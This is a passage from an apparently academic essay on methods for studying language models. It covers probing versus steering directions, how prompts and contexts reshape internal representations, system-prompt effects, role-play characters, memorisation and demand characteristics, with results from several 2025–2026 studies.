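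Walsh and Barkett then looked inside Gemma 3 4B. They wrote 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or already settled, and computed

v = mean activations (settled) − mean activations (open)

at layer 18. This direction works as a simple probe, because the researcher can measure how far the activations for a new prompt lie along it. In 91% of another 756 pairs, the settled version lay further along than the open one. The figure was 81% for the 324 pairs that asked about wagers or investments. It also held for 26 of 28 new pairs written by another model, DeepSeek, and for 9 of 12 of DeepSeek's pairs about risky choices.

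Finally, they steered Gemma along the same direction while it answered 648 prompts about wagers and investments. Positive strengths push towards "settled" and negative ones towards "open":

| Steering strength | Mean change in wager, in francs | Mean change in risk preference |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.09 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.01 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.03 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.05 |
| +150 | +12.8 | −0.08 |

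The median change in wagers was zero in every case. Wagers rose slightly on average whichever way the researchers steered the model, whereas steering a code that controlled risk-taking should have raised wagers one way and lowered them the other. In unsteered prompts, wagers were about 84 francs higher for each standard deviation along the direction, but this difference fell to 5 francs, indistinguishable from zero, once the researchers controlled for the topic, the amount of money and other features of the prompt. Within the matched pairs, a larger difference along the direction did not reliably go with a larger difference in wagers (r = 0.07).

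### What the steering null can support

This null result would be strong evidence if Gemma's wagers were known to depend on whether a loss is realised and steering were known to change how Gemma represents that fact, but neither is clearly established. The researchers estimated the effects of the prompts from 25 models together, so those effects do not show that Gemma 3 4B itself bets differently after paper and realised losses. If it does not, steering should not change its wagers, even along a direction that perfectly encodes the distinction.

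Walsh and Barkett tested the second condition with a positive control, a task in which steering ought to work. Gemma had to label each situation as realised or paper. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of "realised" labels from 14% to 20%, and steering towards "open" lowered it to 12%. Both changes were small but in the expected direction. Even without steering, this small model labelled only 52% of situations correctly, barely better than guessing. The control also used a slightly different direction from the main experiment, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. It is therefore unclear whether steering changed how Gemma represented the loss without affecting its wager, or hardly changed that representation.

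The choice of direction is a less likely cause of the null result. The direction that reads a property best is often a poor one for steering. Suppose, for example, that two of a model's internal numbers each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.9 because both reflect how common the words in the prompt are. When a loss is realised, the first number rises by 1 on average and the second does not change. If the variation is normally distributed, a probe that reads only the first number will be right 69% of the time. A probe that subtracts 0.9 times the second number from the first cancels most of the shared variation and is right 87% of the time. But steering along this better probe's direction would also lower the second number, which realising a loss does not change.

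In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested three models with about 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions, from the mean difference to probes that correct for shared variation, and adjusted the steering strength so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. Walsh and Barkett used the mean difference, so their choice was sensible.

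Steering can change risky choices in other conditions. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, had Gemma 2 9B choose repeatedly between gambles, using the same Markov chain method they had used for colours. They fitted a direction that predicted its preferences from its activations. Adding this direction changed its choices between options such as a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. A direction based on the difference between words like "danger" and words like "safety" had little effect. A direction seems able to capture what a word or situation means without controlling the choice, which fits Walsh and Barkett's interpretation of their own result. However, Zhu and colleagues also searched for the layer where steering had the largest effect and steered at every position in the text, while Walsh and Barkett used one layer and only the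 last position.

Steering along a random direction is another useful control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), doing this at high strengths lowered the rate of the behaviour under study by 7 to 8 percentage points compared with no steering. Steering along a direction taken from a probe gave rates 18 to 34 points above or below those for the random direction, depending on which way the researchers steered. A similar test on Gemma would show whether the small rises in wagers come only from disturbing the model. For now, Walsh and Barkett's null result supports only the claim that steering along this direction, at this layer and position, does not reliably change the wagers of one small model.

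Other experiments support their more general conclusion that a model need not use everything a probe can read. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions that predicted when models would abandon their answers. Removing a direction that scored 0.632, well above chance, had no effect on behaviour, nor did removing one that scored 0.710. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. The directions came from three different models, so 0.778 is not a general threshold, but a statistically significant score was clearly not enough to show that a model used the direction.

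*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later computation. Steering improved substantially, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The unrestricted probes evidently relied partly on information that had little influence on the output.

### Swapping parts of the activations between prompts

The distinction between nuisance and diagnostic variations can also guide an intervention. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, started from questions such as "What is the official language of France?" For each one they had paraphrases, related questions such as "What is the national currency of France?", and questions on other topics. They looked for directions v in the activations that maximise

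(variation along v when the meaning changes) / (variation along v between paraphrases).

A high ratio means that activations along the direction vary with meaning but little with wording. The researchers then replaced the part of the activations along the best directions with the same part from another prompt. They measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. In Llama 3 8B, the average was 0.04 for a replacement from a paraphrase, 0.36 for one from a related question with a different meaning, and 0.99 for one from another topic. The order was the same in all nine models.

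This result is expected if the model keeps meaning apart from wording. But Dasgupta and colleagues had chosen the directions because they vary little between paraphrases, so swapping them between paraphrases also changes the activations less. Matching the swaps for size would test whether the content of the change matters as well. The researchers also swapped the rest of the activations, which should have contained only wording. This changed the output too, and swaps between paraphrases had about as much effect as swaps between prompts with different meanings, so the separation between meaning and wording is incomplete.

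### One internal value, two answers

A paraphrase that changes a model's answer may leave what the model worked out unchanged and affect only later processing. Venkatesh (2026) found a possible example in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*. Asked to count the word "apple" in a list where it appeared ten times, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 every time, but it answered correctly when commas separated the words.

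Venkatesh examined the model's intermediate states by applying its final step, which normally turns the last layer into scores for words, to earlier layers. This gives the number that the model favours at each point. Five wordings of the request gave these results near the end of the network:

| Wording | Number favoured on entering layer 26 | Number favoured on leaving it | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
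| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

At layer 26, 10 was the favoured number for both the original and "how many" wordings, but the two wordings led to different answers. A researcher who saw only the answers might conclude that the model had counted the same list differently. Conversely, "how many" and "tally" led to the same answer although the favoured numbers at layer 26 were different, so getting the same answer from two paraphrases does not guarantee that the model's internal states agree.

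The match at layer 26 covers only the favoured number, not the whole internal state. Since the answers differ, the activations must differ too. Venkatesh places the cause of the error before layer 26.

It is also doubtful that 10 was the model's count. 10 was also the favoured number on entering layer 26 for lists of 11 and 12 apples, so it may have been a common default that happened to be right for ten. Venkatesh relies more on probes, which recovered the number of apples almost perfectly in the early and middle layers. But lists with more apples are also longer, so a probe trained on them could be detecting the length of the text. Testing the probe on a list of nine apples and a banana would help tell the two apart, because the list has ten words but the right count is nine.

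An intervention gave more direct evidence about the error. Each layer contains a block that processes every position separately. When Venkatesh replaced this block's output at layer 26 with its average output for lists of different words, the model answered 11 for ten apples, 11 for eleven and 13 for twelve, instead of 14 each time. The block therefore helps to cause the wrong answer, but replacing its output did not reveal an exact count. According to Venkatesh, the model stores the count correctly but fails to get it to the output. There is good evidence that late processing can change the answer, but weaker evidence that the stored count was correct.

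### Objections to looking inside

Internal methods have problems of their own, although behavioural researchers sometimes treat activations as the final authority. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself, and what a probe measures can shift with the context. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, criticise a popular intervention method, distributed alignment search, which uses training to find a direction whose replacement produces the effect that the researcher predicted. Earlier researchers had found that the method could produce substantial effects even in networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. When a direction is chosen because it produces a certain effect, that effect is weak evidence that the model normally works that way.

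A search limited to simple directions may miss information that has a more complicated form, but allowing more complicated forms makes it even easier to find a mechanism that is not there. A researcher can at least run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model to see how much structure appears without training.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a representation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that machine-learning researchers often use the word for any pattern of activations. Philosophers usually reserve it for states that carry information that guides behaviour, and the direction in Gemma has not yet been shown to meet that standard.

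Philosophers also distinguish the state that carries information from its content, which is what the state is about. A probe can succeed without showing what the content is. Walsh and Barkett's direction might stand for realised losses or for anything finished, since their prompts included settled reimbursements and completed projects. Prompts about other finished things can help distinguish these possibilities. If the direction also responds to a prompt about a film that has ended, it is about something broader than money.

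Williams and colleagues argue that researchers need behavioural evidence to explain mechanisms, because errors and odd cases show what an explanation has to account for. They also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. If they are right, two analyses of a model's internals can give conflicting accounts of its structure and both be useful, so researchers cannot always use activations to settle a dispute between two behavioural theories.

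Rozner and Shain propose studying how a model generalises from a single training example, which avoids the need for probes and directions. They call this perturbation, although it changes the model's parameters rather than its prompt. For example, they briefly train a model to prefer "glam" to "duck" in "A duck quacks", then measure how the odds of "glam" against "duck" change in other sentences. If the model distinguishes the bird from the meat, the odds should change mainly in other sentences about the bird. The method resembles Prasad and colleagues' experiment with relative clauses, but uses one training sentence instead of 20.

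In one experiment, the training example removed the ending "-er" from a word, which forms both nouns such as "teacher" and comparisons such as "taller". In RoBERTa-large, an older model that fills in missing words, training on this example multiplied the odds of the shorter form by about 5.6 in sentences with the same kind of "-er", but hardly changed them in sentences with the other kind. In an untrained copy of the model, the effect spread slightly more between the two kinds than within them, and mostly between words that shared a token. Here the method found structure only in the trained model, passing a control that some internal methods fail.

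The method also worked for the senses of 20 ambiguous nouns. However, comparing activations separated the two kinds of "-er" slightly better when Rozner and Shain could pick the best layer afterwards. The training experiment shows that the distinction affects how the model learns, whereas comparing activations cannot show that it affects what the model does. The experiment still does not show which activations carry the distinction while the model answers a prompt, or how to change them. It also requires access to the parameters, so researchers cannot use it to check claims about closed models.

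## How prompts change the representations they are used to measure

A language model has no activations for the number 49 until it processes text containing that number, and the rest of the text affects those activations. When a researcher asks whether 49 or 51 is larger, the question helps create the activations that produce the answer. Asking whether 49 is odd creates different ones. If the model represents 49 and 51 as close together when the question is about size, it may organise numbers that way in general, or the question may have caused it to do so.

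In a stable structure, the relations among the items stay the same across contexts, and only the way later layers use them changes. In a rebuilt structure, the model computes the relations anew from each context. Because the parameters are fixed in both cases, the two structures are equally repeatable when the context stays the same, so a researcher has to change the context to tell them apart.

### Shifting, rotating and stretching a map

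Many cases fall between these two. On the earlier map of four items, the tools lie 6 units to the left of the reptiles, and the saw and the cobra lie 2 units above the hammer and the gecko. A new context could transform this map in several ways:

- A translation moves every item by the same amount in the same direction.
- A rotation with uniform scaling turns the whole map and enlarges or shrinks it evenly.
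- Axis scaling stretches the width and the height by different amounts.
- An affine map computes each new coordinate as a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus a constant. It can do everything above and can also slant the map.

| Change to the map | Hammer to saw | Hammer to gecko | Saw to gecko |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 6.32 |
| Translation | 2 | 6 | 6.32 |
| Rotation, and doubling the size | 4 | 12 | 12.65 |
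| Axis scaling: a third of the width, three times the height | 6 | 2 | 6.32 |
| Affine: add three times the height to the width | 6.32 | 6 | 2 |

Translation and rotation with uniform scaling never change which items are closest. After the axis scaling in the table, the hammer's nearest neighbour is the gecko instead of the saw, so the map groups the items by danger. The slant makes the saw and the gecko neighbours. Each of these changes is reversible, so all five maps contain the same information. But if a model's similarity judgements follow the distances, its judgements will differ between contexts.

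### Maps from one prompt's activations to another's

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked which of these transformations best describes the effect of changing a prompt. They tested three language models on three sets of texts, and three models that also process images on three sets of pictures. One of the text sets had 1,920 short stories that combined eight emotions with eight topics. A model processed every story twice, once with the prompt "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" At each layer, the researchers recorded the activations at the last position of the input. They then fitted a single map from each story's topic activations to its emotion activations, using four fifths of the stories, and tested it on the rest.

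They modeled the change in activations first as a translation, then with increasingly flexible maps, up to affine maps and finally a small neural network. Translation explained more of the change than any later step added, and the step to affine maps added the next most. Much of a prompt's effect is therefore to move all the items together, which leaves the relations among them unchanged.

The prompt also changed the relations between stories. Near the output, stories with the same emotion were closer together when the prompt asked about emotion. To see which maps could reproduce this, the researchers ran each model with the original prompt, replaced its activations at one layer with the mapped ones, and ran the remaining layers. Translation and rotation with uniform scaling cannot reproduce a new grouping, because they preserve the ranking of distances between stories. Axis scaling recovered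 some of the grouping. Affine maps were the first to come close to the target prompt's grouping, and the neural network did only a little better.

Behaviour followed a different pattern, since translation alone changed many answers. In one example, LLaVA-OneVision answered "yes" when asked whether there were people in a photograph. When its activations were translated towards those for "How many people are in this image?", it answered "five", as it did with the counting prompt's own activations. Each further step brought the answers closer to those for the target prompt. A prompt can therefore change a model's answers without changing how the model relates the items to one another, so researchers cannot infer from the answers alone that the structure changed.

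Another example suggests that a model encodes more information than the prompt requires. The original question was "What is the capital of France?", again with a photograph. Translation towards the counting prompt repeatedly made LLaVA-OneVision answer "two" for different photographs, but rotation with uniform scaling gave the same count as the counting prompt's own activations for five of seven photographs. This map is the same for every photograph, so it cannot supply the individual counts. Either the activations already contained the counts when the question was about France, or the altered activations caused later layers to extract them from the image.

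The model computes each prompt's activations from the text and never converts one set into another, even though affine maps succeed at this. An affine map between lists of several thousand numbers has millions of adjustable weights, and fitting one is much like training many linear probes at once. Because the map worked on new stories, we can conclude that the topic activations already contained information about emotion that a linear probe could read. The prompt about emotion made that information more prominent.

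The researchers also checked whether the maps depended on the exact wording of the target prompt. They wrote three paraphrases of it, fitted a map to the activations for each paraphrase, and tested the map against the activations for the original wording. They tested only two combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3 8B and the emotional stories, maps fitted to the paraphrases did nearly as well as maps fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision and pictures in various artistic styles, they did nearly as well only in the deeper layers. The score also counts the shift common to all the items, so a paraphrase could score well and still alter some relations among the items.

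Changing the context can affect some items in an experiment more than others. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that drew attention to things such as the feelings a word evokes. They measured how far and in which direction each word's activations moved. Judging from their figures for spread, a typical word moved at an angle of about 38 to 50 degrees to the average movement, where 90 degrees would mean that the words had no direction in common. Abstract words tended to deviate more than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, though these correlations were modest.

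### Numbers in many tasks, weekdays in a new order

There is good evidence that representations of small numbers have a stable structure. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) recorded activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three". They tested four models, from BERT to Qwen2.5 7B and a version of it trained further on mathematics. After Procrustes alignment, the maps from different tasks differed by only about 0.010 on average, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. In most tasks, numbers closer in size had more similar activations.

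The maps for different tasks had similar shapes but mostly lay along different directions. In the mathematical version of Qwen, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. A probe trained on sentences about quantities might therefore fail on sentences about order, even though the relations among the numbers are the same. Sentences about odd and prime numbers were an exception, with a more distinct structure.

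None of these sentences contradicted the usual order of the numbers. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) created such a conflict with the days of the week. Language models normally represent the days as a ring, with Sunday next to Monday. They told models that the normal order no longer applied and that the only valid one was, for example, a cycle starting with Wednesday and Monday. They then used RSA to compare the activations at the end of the prompt with both orders. In Gemma 4 31B, the correlation was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the normal one, averaged over ten random orders. The activations also matched the new order better when the prompt merely mentioned a day or contained a short story about it.

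When the prompt described the days as a hierarchy of parents and children, the ring disappeared and the activations reflected each day's level in the hierarchy. This is hard to explain if the model only put new labels on a stored ring. David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds the new structure from nothing or reshapes the one it learned in training.

The researchers also replaced one day's activations with another's. Gemma then named the day that follows the substituted one, using the new order when the prompt had redefined the week and the normal order otherwise. The model therefore uses both the identity of the day and the order in the prompt. This doesn't show that it uses the ring, because it could instead find the substituted day in the list it was given and pick the next entry. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not shown which direction in the activations produces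 the effect.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found the normal order of the week harder to displace. They gave Llama 3.1 8B many pairs of days that were neighbours in a new ring, without stating a rule. The normal ring still dominated the activations, and the new one appeared only in directions along which the activations varied less. Given enough pairs, the model still predicted neighbours in the new ring well. With unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird", which have no strong order, the new structure came to dominate the activations.

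David and Fomin attribute the difference to their use of an explicit rule and to where they read the activations. Position did matter in Gemma, where the activations at the day's own name still followed the normal week and the new order emerged towards the end of the sentence. This may also help explain why the numbers looked so stable, since those measurements were taken at the number itself, where every sentence has the same word. The choice of model could be another reason, since Llama 3.1 8B did not form a clear version of the new order in David and Fomin's experiments either, and Qwen3.5 9B kept the normal one.

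### Factuality during a conversation

A direction in the activations can even reverse its apparent meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction that separates true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", added "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and recorded the activations at that word. This gave them a true and a false answer to every question, whichever the model would have chosen. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart and summarised its performance on other questions with a margin score:

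margin = Σ [score of the true answer − score of the false answer].

If the classifier scores the true answer 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are reversed, the question subtracts 5. A negative total means the classifier mostly classifies false answers as true.

As a warm-up exercise, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer to every question. After two examples, the margin was negative. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, as the instructions required. The classifier may have found a code for the answer the model is supposed to give rather than a code for truth, since the two nearly always coincide in ordinary conversation.

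They therefore trained a new classifier on both opposite-day and ordinary examples, so that it had to recognise true answers in both. Then they gave Gemma a transcript in which a model makes increasingly strange claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for chakra questions became negative. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%. A conversation about the model's consciousness had a similar effect, although the correct answers there are more open to dispute.

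Gemma had not written either conversation, but the results were similar when it took part in a version of the consciousness conversation. Science-fiction stories changed the margin much less. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the representations change with the role a model is playing.

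Despite these reversals, another direction may still have separated true from false answers about chakras. To find out, a researcher could train a classifier on conversations in which the model takes different positions on many topics, then test it on a new topic and conversation. If it still worked, the model would have a stable code for truth that the earlier classifiers had missed. If such classifiers kept failing, a stable code would become less likely, at least one that a linear classifier can detect.

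The effect of steering can reverse in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues identified a direction from activations just before the answer. Steering along it made Gemma more likely to say "yes" when no conversation came first. After the chakra conversation, the same intervention made Gemma more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras. For the consciousness questions, its effect was similar before and after the conversation. A positive control in one context therefore does not guarantee that steering will work as intended in another.

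### Instructions, examples and system prompts

A researcher can ask a language model for capital cities with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or with demonstrations, such as "Japan: Tokyo" and "Chile: Santiago". The correct answer for Egypt is the same either way. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether the model also represents the task the same way. They studied about 50 simple tasks and focused on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

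For each task, they averaged every head's output over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then inserted that average while the model processed a prompt that did not convey the task, and measured how much the correct answer's probability rose. They did this separately for instructions and demonstrations, and picked the 20 heads with the largest effects for each. The two sets shared 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model has about 1,000 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 on average. The overlap is far greater than chance, but most of the selected heads differ.

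Part of the difference may come from the method. For demonstrations, the uninformative prompts were examples with shuffled answers, which still show the model what an answer looks like, while for instructions they were unrelated text or instructions for other tasks. Different heads could also pass the same information to later layers. In the heads common to both sets, the outputs for instructions and demonstrations were indeed more alike in later layers. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a common representation that their method missed. For now, researchers should not treat demonstrations as another paraphrase of an instruction, even when both produce the same answers.

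Text that does not mention the task can matter as well. A system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message, such as "You are a Shakespearean actor". Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured the effects of 20 system prompts on 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They put 100 questions to each model with and without each prompt, and compared the activations layer by layer with a score called centred kernel alignment. The score is 1 if the relations among the activations are the same in both cases, and they counted a layer as changed if it fell below 0.95. Averaged over the 14 smaller models, the results were:

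| Type of system prompt | Share of layers changed |
|---|---|
| A persona | 50% |
| An output format | 45% |
| A subject area | 26% |
| Safety rules | 7% |
| Minimal instructions | 5% |

The share varied just as much between models. Across all the prompts, it was 4% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 69% for OLMo 2 7B. Finding that a system prompt makes no difference in one model therefore doesn't show that it makes none in another.

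In the 14 smaller models, a probe could identify the type of system prompt at every layer with at least 85% accuracy, so the low figure for safety rules does not mean that the rules had no effect on the activations. The alignment score is also unaffected by any shift common to all the activations, and in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments such a shift was enough to change answers. Usama and Chang compared the activations of the words within each question, so their figures do not directly measure how much a persona changes the relations among concepts such as tools and reptiles.

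### Choosing contexts and limiting the claim

The simplest precaution is to use the same system prompt, instructions and preceding text for every item, and to read the activations at the same position and layer. The conclusion then applies only to that context, and the researcher should say so. One experiment can support a modest claim such as "With this prompt, the model's activations at the end of the question are closer for 49 and 51 than for 49 and 59." In a company's chat application, the researcher may not know the context, because the company's own system prompt can come before every question.

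A broader claim requires a sample of contexts, which the researcher can analyse as a random factor, as with paraphrases. The sample should vary the task as well as the wording, because GPT-3's similarity ratings, for instance, gave a different map from its other judgements. To claim that a structure is stable, the researcher also needs contexts that conflict with it, such as prompts that declare an opposite day or redefine the week.

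The next step is to check whether what the contexts have in common is enough for the claim. Suppose the similarity tables from two contexts correlate at 0.60, and each table has a reliability of 0.90. Correcting for noise gives 0.60/0.90, or 0.67, so the contexts share about 44% of their reliable variation. That might be enough to claim that the model separates tools from reptiles everywhere, but not to claim that the hammer's nearest neighbour is always the saw. Some claims survive changes that would refute others:

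| Claim | Changes of context that do not affect it | A change that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model distinguishes 49 from 51 | Any transformation that keeps their activations apart | The two numbers get the same activations |
| 49 is closer to 51 than to 59 | Translation, and rotation with uniform scaling | Stretching that reverses the order of the distances |
| Activations further along a given direction stand for larger numbers | Translation and uniform scaling | A rotation that turns the code for size away from that direction |

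Researchers should train a probe in several contexts and test it in one left out of training. Lampinen and colleagues' second classifier shows that adding one unusual context to the training data may not be enough.

### The same problem with human subjects

Psychologists also influence what they measure. A survey question about someone's marriage can bring it to mind and affect how satisfied they later say they are with life. People's concepts also vary with context. A piano is a musical instrument to someone at a concert, but mainly a heavy object to someone carrying it upstairs. In the classical view, people retrieve a stable concept and then adapt it to the situation, but some cognitive scientists argue that people form every concept for the occasion. Hu and colleagues' work on 1,000 words offers a compromise, in which the relations among concepts stay fairly consistent while each context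 shifts the concepts in its own way. However, their evidence comes from models and mainly concerns how far different models agree.

People can also learn new relations among familiar things during an experiment. Park and colleagues cite studies that gave human subjects similar tasks, with pictures instead of words, and found very similar results.

A person who has answered a question cannot return to their earlier state, so psychologists can only estimate the question's effect by averaging over many people. With an open model, a researcher can run the same 1,920 stories through the same parameters under both prompts and compare every activation. This makes the effect of a context much easier to measure, but it does not provide a measurement without any context. Even in their neutral baseline, Hu and colleagues told the model to think of the word as a concept.

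## How a language model differs from a human subject

Psychologists can usually take several things about their participants for granted. Participants are separate people, few of them have read about the study, and the same person answers the first question and the last. As Millière and Rathkopf point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), inferences from human experiments rest on many such background assumptions, and there is no reason to expect all of them to hold for language models. Where they fail, the failure sometimes makes the experimenter's work easier and sometimes weakens the conclusion:

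| Usual situation with people | Is it the same for a model? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trials affect later ones | Only within one conversation | Both conditions can start from the same state |
| People get tired | No | Millions of trials are possible |
| Researchers mainly observe behaviour | Not with open models | Researchers can also test claims about internal states |
| Participants are separate individuals | No, all runs share the same parameters | More runs do not amount to a larger population |
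| Participants do not know the published result | Often not | The model may be repeating a known finding |
| Nobody has trained participants for the researcher's questions | Often not, because of post-training | An answer may reflect what the training rewarded |
| The same person answers throughout | Only partly | A new wording may change the character that answers |
| Participants may guess the purpose | Yes, at least sometimes | Researchers have to check for it, as they do with people |

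### Starting again from the same state

Someone who has just judged "The keys to the cabinet" will read "The key to the cabinet" with the first phrase in mind. Psychologists call this carry-over and can avoid it by giving each version to a different group, but the groups may then differ for reasons unrelated to the wording. If everyone gets both versions in varying order, the carry-over is balanced but still present.

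A language model's parameters stay fixed during the experiment, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless the surrounding software saves it, as some chat applications do. The researcher can therefore give both versions of a prompt to the same system in the same initial state. If the model's log-probabilities are available, the researcher can measure the effect of replacing "keys" with "key" in one sentence by subtracting one log-probability from the other. If two groups of 100 people each saw a different version, and their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, differences between people alone would give the estimated effect a standard error of 10 × √(2/100), or 1.4 points. The subtraction has no such error, but its result applies only to that sentence and that model.

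A researcher can also go back to any point in a conversation, change one sentence and let the model continue from there. Fatigue isn't a problem either, because the model has the same parameters in the thousandth conversation as in the first.

Sometimes, though, a reset makes the experiment less like the human one. Wang and colleagues had four models make 25 decisions about dividing 100 points between two accounts, with exchange rates that changed each time. The models received the decisions either one at a time in a running conversation or all together in a single prompt. Wang and colleagues scored consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means one fixed set of preferences could explain all 25 decisions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored lower with the single prompt, while the format made no difference to the scores of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

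In both versions, the model's earlier decisions were in its context when it made later ones, so it could have been consistent by following its own example. Using 25 separate conversations would remove this influence and better test whether the model has stable preferences. The running conversation is better for comparing the model with people, who remember their earlier choices.

### What the model may already know

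Testing a sample of people shows which features of mental organisation are common and which are peculiar to one person, but repeated runs of one model cannot show this. An experiment on one model is more like a neuropsychologist's study of a single patient, which can provide excellent evidence about that patient.

Psychologists normally exclude participants who already know too much about an experiment, but a model's training text may include the original paper, its stimuli and many summaries of its result. If a model rates 49 and 51 as harder to compare than 41 and 59, it may be repeating a well-known finding about people.

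*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) discusses memorisation as a threat to studies that use models in place of people. It also describes a test of models on 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Memorisation cannot explain the second figure, because a model that had memorised the results would have reproduced the null results too. The models may have been predicting the effect the experimenters hoped to find, or their answers may have varied less than people's, making even trivial differences significant.

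New stimuli guard against a model having memorised the test items, but it may still have memorised the result. Testing an unpublished prediction, or one that contradicts the familiar finding, is a better safeguard. The researcher can also describe the design to the model in a separate conversation and ask what result to expect. If the model answers wrongly, recall is a less likely explanation of its behaviour. A correct answer is consistent with recall but does not prove it, because the model may have inferred the result from general knowledge.

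Post-training is another complication. After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further to give answers that human evaluators prefer. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that begins "Mao Zedong was". A model trained to be neutral will probably continue with facts. Lin expects that, without post-training, a model trained only on English text would be more negative, and one trained only on simplified Chinese text perhaps more positive. A difference between two models' answers may therefore come from what their developers rewarded rather than from how the models represent the topic.

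People also learn which answers others approve of, but a psychologist cannot test them as they were before they learned this. Researchers can do roughly that with some open models, because the developers also release the base model, which has had no post-training. If a pattern appears in both the base model and the post-trained model, post-training did not create it, but a pattern may be missing from the base model only because that model handles instructions poorly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) for the point that a base model may be unable to answer a false-belief test in the required format and still show the tested ability in the probabilities it gives to different endings.

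### Which character is answering

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider a game in which a language model takes the first role. A person in that role might choose a teapot and answer every question with it in mind, but the model only keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones, without settling on an object. If the other player gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits equally well.

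Shanahan and colleagues think that a model's character works in the same way. A base model continues a text as similar texts in its training data would continue. If the prompt introduces a helpful assistant, the model writes what such an assistant would plausibly say, and the rest of the conversation can refine or replace this role. The result is a range of possible characters rather than one fixed character:

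P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(answer | character, prompt).

Suppose one wording of the transparent-bag story makes the model answer like a careful puzzle-solver 80% of the time and like a careless forum poster the other 20%. If the puzzle-solver is right in 95% of cases and the forum poster in 40%, overall accuracy is 84%. A chattier paraphrase that makes the two characters equally likely would lower accuracy to 67.5%, even though each character still handles the story the same way. An experimenter could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the paraphrase had disrupted the model's representation of Sam's belief.

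The formula describes only the model's answers, and Shanahan and colleagues do not claim that the model stores a set of characters. They wrote mainly about base models, and post-training makes one character much more likely than the rest. A reasoning model can also choose an object in its hidden reasoning before the first question, a solution that Shanahan and colleagues anticipated. The choice stays fixed only if that reasoning remains in the context.

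Some results depend on the assigned persona more than others. Wang and colleagues gave models personas that differed in age, education, occupation and other respects. Personas such as an occupation changed the models' preferences in economic games, but no persona significantly changed the consistency of their decisions about the 100 points. A property that stays the same across personas is more likely to be part of the model's own organisation. However, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored almost 1 without a persona, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a moderate disturbance.

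### Demand characteristics

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes a search for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. Participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, and the experimenter took away their watches and left. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, a card told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. They still tended to continue for several hours, and later said they had thought it was something like an endurance test.

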